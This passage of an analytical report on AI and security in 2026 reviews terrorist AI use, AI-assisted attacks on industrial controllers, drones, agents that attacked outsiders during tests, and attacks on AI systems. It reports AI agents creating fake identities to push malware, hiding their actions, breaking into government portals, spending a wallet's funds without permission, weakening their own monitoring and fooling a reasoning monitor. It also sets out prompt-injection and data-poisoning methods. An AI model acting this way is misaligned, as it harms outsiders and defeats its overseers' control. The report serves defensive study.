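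Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains that leaders set up dedicated teams, brought in trainers from abroad and let only trusted members use the tools. This effort was more organised than anything in the lone-attacker cases. The restrictions suggest that the leaders, at least, thought AI was helping them, since organisations don't usually restrict access to tools they consider useless.

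It is less certain whether AI did help. The interviewees described their own side's methods from memory, and they couldn't compare the same missions with and without AI. One story suggests that good advice wasn't enough. The ISWAP faction asked AI how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

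ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, when they killed 384 people, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. The increase may not be due to AI, because a group's attacks can also increase when it gains recruits, weapons or territory. Since the leaders restricted access to AI, a better test would be to compare units that had it with similar units that didn't. If the units with access had improved more, AI would be a more likely cause, though leaders may have given access to their best units first.

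Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Most of her interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than they are today. The trials of novices in biology laboratories are better evidence of how much AI helps with that kind of work.

### Intrusions into industrial systems

In August 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and other American agencies warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens' S7 series of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that switch equipment such as pumps on and off (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*).

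Attackers used AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers and for their actions once inside, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). The controllers were exposed, meaning that outsiders could reach them over a network. Agencies considered manufacturing, energy, water, and food and agriculture to be at significant risk.

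Exposed controllers were a problem long before AI could write such scripts. Water Online's *SWAN Corner* also blames the divide between the staff who run a utility's office computers and those who run its machinery. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) likewise says AI makes it easier to exploit weaknesses that experts had warned about for years. In attacks on ordinary networks, too, AI has mostly sped up familiar methods.

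The same month, hackers attacked a series of American water systems. Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026). The industrial security company Dragos has since judged that Iran-linked malware used against a water utility was simple and probably written by AI, as Monitum OT (2026) reports in *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written*. This brief, second-hand account doesn't name the utility or describe any effect on its equipment. A person could also have written simple code, so the judgement about AI isn't convincing without supporting evidence.

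Neither the agencies' warning nor Dragos's judgement establishes that AI-written code damaged equipment or disrupted a water supply. An attacker who gets into a controller still has to learn what it controls. A value of 70 in its memory might be a tank level, a temperature or an unused setting. Even a harmful command may fail because a separate safety device stops the pump or an operator notices and takes over by hand.

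Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers attack 500 utilities. They get into the controllers at 40% of them, understand the plant well enough to do harm in 10% of those cases, and defeat the safety devices in 20% of the cases where they understand it. Four utilities suffer damage. If AI doubles the share of utilities whose controllers they get into, that number rises to eight. If AI instead raises the share of plants they understand from 10% to 40%, it rises to 16.

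There is some evidence that AI can help with that middle step. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking the kind of PLCs that water utilities use. Mythos Preview also completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but neither result comes from a working plant.

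The phrase "critical infrastructure" can make the record of physical attacks look worse than it is. CISA's counts of incidents at infrastructure operators can include an attack on a water company's billing records, even though such an attack can't control the pumps. Incident reports would be much more informative if they stated whether the attacker reached a controller, whether they changed anything on it, how the equipment responded, and which of these steps involved AI.

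### What an autonomous drone does

Nearly every modern drone has some automation. The simplest kind is stabilised flight. Sensors measure the drone's tilt and rotation many times a second, and software adjusts the motors to keep it level, so the pilot only has to steer. At the next level, the pilot enters a list of coordinates and the drone flies to each in turn, usually by satellite navigation. This works for attacking a building but not a moving vehicle.

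With target lock, a person picks out an object in the drone's video, and software follows it and steers the drone towards it. The drone can then finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. With autonomous target selection, the software itself searches the video for anything that fits a description, such as a tank, and decides which one to attack.

A swarm adds coordination between drones. If two find the same vehicle, they can coordinate so that one looks for something else. Drones launched together aren't necessarily a swarm, since each may have its own pilot. Drones can also coordinate without choosing targets, as they do in light shows.

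Target lock lowers an attacker's costs more than replacing the pilot does. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target only 20% of the time, mostly because jamming cuts the link. Each hit costs $2,500 on average. If adding a $100 target-lock device raises the hit rate to 50%, each hit costs $1,200. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an army with plenty of pilots would still pay for autonomy.

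### Drones in war and in the hands of armed groups

Vision of Humanity reports that systems that select targets autonomously are in use in conflicts such as Ukraine. It also reports that the time from identifying a target to firing has fallen from about a day for cruise missiles in the 1990s to as little as five seconds. These figures are for very different weapons, and planning a missile strike on a distant building involves far more than attacking a vehicle already in view. Still, five seconds gives a person very little time to check whether the vehicle is an ambulance.

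Non-state armed groups also use drones, though the known cases involve much less autonomy. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* describes ISWAP's attempt to attack a Nigerian military base with four grenade-carrying drones, the group's first direct drone attack. Four human pilots could have done that with ordinary stabilised drones. CSIS reports that in 2023 Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. That flight meant carrying a heavy load across a border, which doesn't require object recognition.

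CSIS expects terrorists could adapt freely available image-recognition software to find targets without satellite navigation. There seems to be no confirmed case of a non-state group attacking with a self-coordinating swarm or with drones that chose their own victims. The ten-year deadline for the 2018 forecasts is a little over a year away.

Defences have also improved. According to CSIS, the war in Ukraine has sped up the use of AI to detect drones by sound and to intercept them cheaply. This weakens the 2018 argument that defenders would have to spend far more than attackers, because that argument assumed expensive equipment. If an interceptor costs $2,000 and hits half the time, stopping a drone costs $4,000 on average, compared with $10,000 for a missile that never misses. A defender facing $1,000 drones would still spend four times as much as the attacker, but that is worthwhile if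 each drone would otherwise destroy a $100,000 transformer.

These invented prices leave out the crews and sensors, which a city would still need at every market and stadium.

Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss a possible basis for an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026). They agreed to start developing international rules but didn't decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Even a binding treaty wouldn't directly stop armed groups, which don't sign treaties, though it could make some components harder for them to buy.

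### Why there are fewer cases than in cyberspace

CrowdStrike observed 126 attacks by AI agents in October 2026, while ICCT identified about a dozen physical plots in nearly two years. The counts cover different places and kinds of event, and one hacking campaign can have hundreds of targets, but the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain fully.

From the reasoning about costs, we would expect a gap like this, and we would expect physical attacks to grow mostly where hardware was already cheap. The ISWAP drones fit the second expectation. The motorcycle training is an extreme example of a bottleneck that advice didn't remove.

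Many attackers also have little need for AI. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that groups prefer reliable methods because a failure can expose or kill them. Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory, as summarised by the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke, is that extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and available off the shelf. A chatbot meets all of these conditions. Software for choosing targets doesn't yet, but it could if manufacturers build it into ordinary drones.

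Policing probably accounts for part of the gap. A hacker can work from a country that won't arrest them, but somebody planning a bombing has to buy things and travel, and may need to recruit people. If an attack takes five such steps and each carries a 10% risk of discovery, the police have a 41% chance of finding out in time. If AI lets the attacker skip two of them, the chance falls to 27%. But asking a company's chatbot for help also adds a risk for the attacker, because it creates a record that the company can read.

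That record helps only if someone acts on it, which is why the alleged silence about the Tumbler Ridge attacker matters. But reporting every worrying conversation would mean reporting many innocent people. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of the plotters but wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the reports would concern a real plotter, so staff would have to investigate before calling the police.

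Under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the missing attacks, because a bombing or a school shooting is harder to hide than a data theft at a company. Investigators can still miss the part AI played. In Las Vegas, the police announced ChatGPT's role while they still had data to recover from a laptop, a phone and a smartwatch. If an attacker runs an open-weight model and destroys the computer, there may be no evidence that AI was used. Water utilities can also keep a failed intrusion quiet, so the record of industrial attacks is probably less complete than the record of violent ones.

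Evidence about attacks can take months or longer to become public. The charge sheet in the Delhi case came six months after the bombing, and the Tumbler Ridge chat logs became public ten months after the shooting. Juelich's study appeared in 2026, but most of her interviews were at least a year and a half old by then. The public record at the end of 2026 therefore mostly covers what people did with the chatbots of 2023 to 2025. If attackers have started using the much more capable agents of 2026, court documents may not show it until well into 2027.

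These explanations lead to different expectations. If materials are the main obstacle, better AI should lead to more shootings and vehicle attacks but few more bombings. If the main cause is delay, AI should appear in a growing share of old cases as they reach court, and police should start finding target-recognition software on drones they seize from armed groups. For now, hardware, practice and the reliability of older methods seem to explain most of the gap, because they also explain why Boko Haram kept using conventional weapons even though it had dedicated AI teams.

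## AI systems that attacked without instructions

The hackers and bombers described so far chose their own targets and used AI to help attack them. In 2026, AI developers and testers also disclosed cases in which AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Most of these cases happened during training or testing, where developers often run models with fewer safeguards and keep records they can search.

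### The AISI test of July 2026

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, and the agents' task was to find a flag hidden in a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access on so the agents could download tools. Nobody told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or not to deceive people. It hadn't been clear that models trained to respect limits needed to be told this.

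Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target might install. The model researched the project's maintainers, then used fake accounts to pressure one of them. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), it told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

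Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent decisions. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Its investigation found no real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

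### Whether the model knew the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident at AISI to find out how much this mattered.

A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so during a long task it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 proposed the malicious change and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet connection was real. The model continued from the edited summary in a simulation without internet access. The researchers also asked the model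 separately about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The model could therefore answer correctly when asked, but its answer had little effect on what it did. An explicit ban changed its behaviour far more than facts about the victim did.

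When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting it. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake.

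All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to finish the task. The one-sidedness is some evidence for that, but bad arguments are easier to overlook when their conclusion is true. Since the maintainer was real, the researchers may have missed invalid arguments for that conclusion.

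### How newer models behaved

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Each model had a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason they gave in their written reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
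|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a workable attack, so it might have gone further if attacking had been easier.

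Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from this suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have acted differently on a real network.

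The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In a test Anthropic built, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time in Anthropic's tests, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic and AISI didn't measure exactly the same behaviour, but a gap this wide means neither figure is a good estimate of how often these models would attack somebody in ordinary use.

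### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The Australian government said the agent had reached non-public files as well as public ones (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

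Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) explains that an OpenAI agent found a way to make a server run its instructions through a public reporting interface, so it didn't need a stolen password. The agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. The company didn't know about the activity for about two months, until it reviewed old records in mid-August after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It then took nearly four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

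It emailed the news to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email the next day but didn't inform the country's cyber intelligence agency until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Before the email arrived, Services Australia had no warning of the weakness, which could be exploited without a password and which somebody else might also have found.

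The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the incident had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most, like the Medicare breach, dated from May or June. Not all the cases were break-ins. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six published in September included agents hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

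One case closely resembles the Medicare breach. An agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, then went ahead. OpenAI's report doesn't name the website, so it isn't clear whether it was one of the four Australian systems.

In another case, on 26 June, a model found details of a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete a task. It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that anyone could steal the funds and that they were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI didn't discover this until September. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some agents also weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission.

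The concentration of cases in May and June doesn't prove that agents behaved worst then. OpenAI found many of the cases by searching old records, so the dates partly reflect which records it has searched. It has also since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, which should prevent many later cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that more disclosures will follow but that none will be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

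### Competing explanations

AISI attributes the attacks mainly to the agents' persistence. Its challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, so it kept trying other routes. Anthropic's high rates in a test with no permitted solution also fit this explanation. But some of AISI's agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

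Agents may be so persistent because of how they are trained. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, often using another AI model to grade the results. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when the grader fails to notice cheating, it rewards the agent for it, which makes cheating more likely next time. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the answers as correct despite how the agent had obtained them.

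Anthropic examined its training records and found biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks don't directly reward such reasoning. The habit could still have formed at an earlier stage, and the company found no single root cause. It also found that more training on good behaviour reduced the problem.

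Some agents may have misread what they were allowed to do. This fits one of four incidents that Anthropic investigated separately from AISI's, all in hacking exercises mistakenly left connected to the internet. In that incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the incident with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

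Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain as a misreading of what it was permitted to do, because a model that had only misunderstood the situation should have stopped once somebody corrected it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In replays, it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In AISI's replays, even clear statements that the victim was real weren't enough, and only the ban made a large difference.

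An agent may also have goals of its own, in which case it might keep attacking after finishing its task, or gather money and access that the task didn't require. Anthropic found no sign of this in its four incidents, and one of the models stopped its attack once it identified its environment as real. AISI likewise concluded that its agents acted to complete their task, and none tried to break out of the test environment.

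The strongest evidence against persistence as the explanation is that AISI's agent hid what it had done and that agents helped each other, neither of which happened in Anthropic's incidents. However, an agent pursuing only the flag would also have had reason to do both. A useful experiment would be to give the agent the flag halfway through an attack. Stopping and cleaning up would support the persistence explanation, whereas continuing to deceive the maintainer would suggest some other goal.

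All of these explanations rely partly on what models write about their own reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behavior. For now, persistence that training encouraged or failed to prevent seems to best explain most cases, though in some the models also seem to have misread what they were permitted to do. The explanation that models were pursuing independent goals has the least support.

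### What this means for defenders

Many defences rely on assumptions about what attackers want. Organisations give the strongest protection to whatever a thief could sell or a spy could use, so a website that publishes health statistics would rank low. But an agent may break into that website just because it needs a number stored there for its task. The owner can't see the task, so the data's value to thieves and spies is a poor guide to the risk.

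Punishment doesn't deter AI agents the way it deters people. A burglar who is noticed may leave, partly for fear of prison, but AISI's agent disputed the warning it received. Fines and lawsuits can still influence the companies that run agents.

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can also fail. Anthropic tested such a monitor on records of its own incidents, and it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that watched for harmful actions and blocked them as they happened caught this behaviour reliably.

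Limiting what an agent can reach helps regardless of why it attacks. An agent with no connection to GitHub can't deceive a maintainer there, whether it's persistent, confused or pursuing its own goal. The same limits help if an outsider has hijacked the agent. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

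But many useful agents need the internet. A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because an agent doing health research has a good reason to visit a site with health statistics. The agent's operator would also have to restrict what it can send to each site, which is harder. Limits can also fail through human error. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model's prompt stated that it had no internet access, and nobody had checked that this was true.

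## Attacks on AI systems themselves

An agent can also do harm because an outsider has taken control of it. Attackers can use prompt injection or data poisoning, tamper with the software around a model, or steal its weights. Some of these attacks exploit the way language models work, while others apply old methods to AI systems.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. When somebody asks an assistant to summarise an email, the sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the email. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to follow instructions only in the first two. But the model runs the same calculations on every token, so this training makes it likely, but not certain, that the model will ignore instructions in the email. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices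 to a stranger, the model may follow it.

Databases have a similar weakness when a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command. A visitor who types a command instead of a name can copy or delete records. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database interprets the command before it handles the text. Britain's NCSC argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models don't separate instructions from other text this way, and that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

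Security researchers call the hijacked assistant a confused deputy, because the attacker has no access to the invoices but can trick a program that does. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another danger for agents with long-term memory. An instruction that gets into the memory can take effect during a later task, after any check of the original email. Harmful instructions can also spread from one agent to another.

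Training has made single attacks less reliable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, reports tests with strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and with 100 attempts, in 63.0%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack consistently. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can send another email with almost no effort.

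A defence can also look stronger than it is if nobody has tested it with attacks designed to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

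The most dependable protection is therefore to limit what a hijacked agent can do. An attacker who wants to steal data this way needs an agent that reads outsiders' text, has access to private information and can send something out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, even if the model follows the injected instructions every time. For example, if an assistant can only save draft replies, the invoices won't go to anyone unless the user sends the draft.

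*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more flexible version called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending an invoice to an address that appeared only in a stranger's email. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It can't stop false information in a stranger's email from ending up in the agent's summary.

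Asking a person to approve an agent's actions helps less than it might seem. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop of 30 experts on these risks. They point out that a supervisor may see only the final result and miss an important earlier step, and that the agent may act faster than anyone can check.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning changes a model before anyone uses it, unlike prompt injection, which affects an agent while it works. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, but a backdoor, like those planted in the robot experiments, is harder to notice. In a language model, the trigger that activates a backdoor can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

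Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a behaviour in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish when the trigger appeared, was harmless.

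About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, poisoning that model would have taken more than 5,000 documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. A likely reason larger models did not require more documents is that the trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text does little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

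The leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and developers train them further after this stage, which can weaken a backdoor. Planting a complicated behaviour, such as leaking passwords, may also take more documents than planting gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later studied more dangerous backdoors in agents, including an attack designed to run an outsider's code.

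Getting documents into training data can be cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, studied collections that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. Anyone who buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large collections, which is 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

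Defenders can remove suspicious documents before training, reduce their influence during training, or look for a backdoor afterwards. Filtering alone isn't enough, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. Searching the finished model is difficult because the defender doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing a million a second would take about four years. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores ways to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown. For now, developers can best protect themselves by recording where their data comes from, filtering it, and giving the finished model no more access than it needs.

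### Tampered tools and packages

Most software includes packages that other people wrote, and a programmer may install hundreds of them without reading the code. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. These versions remained available for about five hours. The security company Wiz reported that the malware looked for AI assistants on each victim's computer and prompted them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Wiz found more than 1,000 working GitHub access tokens in the stolen data. In the 2026 attack on Cline, by contrast, attackers started with an AI system, using a prompt injection that helped them publish a tampered package.

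AI models also create a new security risk when they recommend software packages that don't exist, because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for somebody to install it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open-weight models didn't exist. Newer models probably invent fewer, but agents now install packages themselves, so a person may never see the name.

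Organisations can reduce the risk by approving packages in advance, checking that each release comes from its maker, and waiting a few days before installing it. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx. But waiting delays patches, so urgent security updates need a faster route.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

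The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious advert and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. The engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

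In September, the attackers contacted a second engineer through a recruitment site, posing as a project director at an invented company. Muncaster (2026) explains in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that a fake interviewer gained the engineer's trust by sharing a social media account full of personal photos and videos. The engineer then downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. It contained malware that his security software missed.

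On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into two more computers, belonging to the first engineer and a third engineer. On the first engineer's machine they found a token, a digital pass for running new software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used the token to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments. Within four minutes, they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they went on to take other currencies. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, because they could make Binance's systems approve the payments.

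In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps used a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and a token with too much power, and Segal noted that none of them required an AI model. An investigator quoted by Greig said the laundering, which involved about 40,000 transactions, was probably done by ordinary automation with human oversight.

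It is unclear how much the AI tool mattered to the attack. A skilled group already inside the company might have reached the engineers' computers without it. The attackers may have used prompt injection, or they may have given the tool instructions while logged in as an employee. In the second case, the main fault was that the tool let one engineer reach other engineers' computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

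Segal called the theft the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools. In a smaller incident 14 months earlier, the Nx attackers had used their victims' AI assistants to search for passwords.

Several inexpensive measures could have interrupted the attack. Segal recommends running a stranger's code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He also advises companies to promise not to punish employees who report an infection from a job interview, since they may otherwise keep quiet to hide their job search. A token with narrower permissions, or a delay on very large withdrawals, would have helped even after the attackers got in. By 3 November, exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money.

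### Theft of model weights

Attackers who can spend five months getting into a cryptocurrency exchange could do the same to an AI company. Model weights are especially attractive targets because they are just files, and anyone who copies them gets the result of a training run without paying for it.

Outsiders can even learn a few of a model's weights by asking it questions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 by analysing the models' answers. But one layer is a tiny part of a model and can't run by itself. To get the rest, a thief has to break in or recruit an insider.

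RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SL), each based on the strongest attacker it should usually withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
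| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

The levels help a company decide which defences it needs, but their dollar amounts date from 2024 and mostly represent human labour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, so $10,000 would now pay for nearly 60 attempts to break into a similar network. A company that met SL2 two years ago may no longer be safe from an attacker with an SL2 budget.

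A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't recall stolen model weights. The copied model keeps working on the thief's computers, where the company can't monitor its use or update its safeguards. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but by then too many people had downloaded them for the takedowns to contain the leak.

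The advantage from stealing a model shrinks over time. If open-weight models are about six months behind the best ones, anyone can download something as good as the stolen model after about six months. A thief could still do serious damage in that time if the model can find flaws that defenders haven't yet fixed.

Model weights are such large files that limiting outgoing data can greatly slow their theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in under three hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 116 days, giving the company much more time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that companies use hardware that protects the weights while the model is running, and tamper-resistant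 modules to store them. These measures, combined with giving fewer people access, are probably the best current defence, though RAND judged that stopping the most capable states would take years of further investment.

### Attacks on data centres

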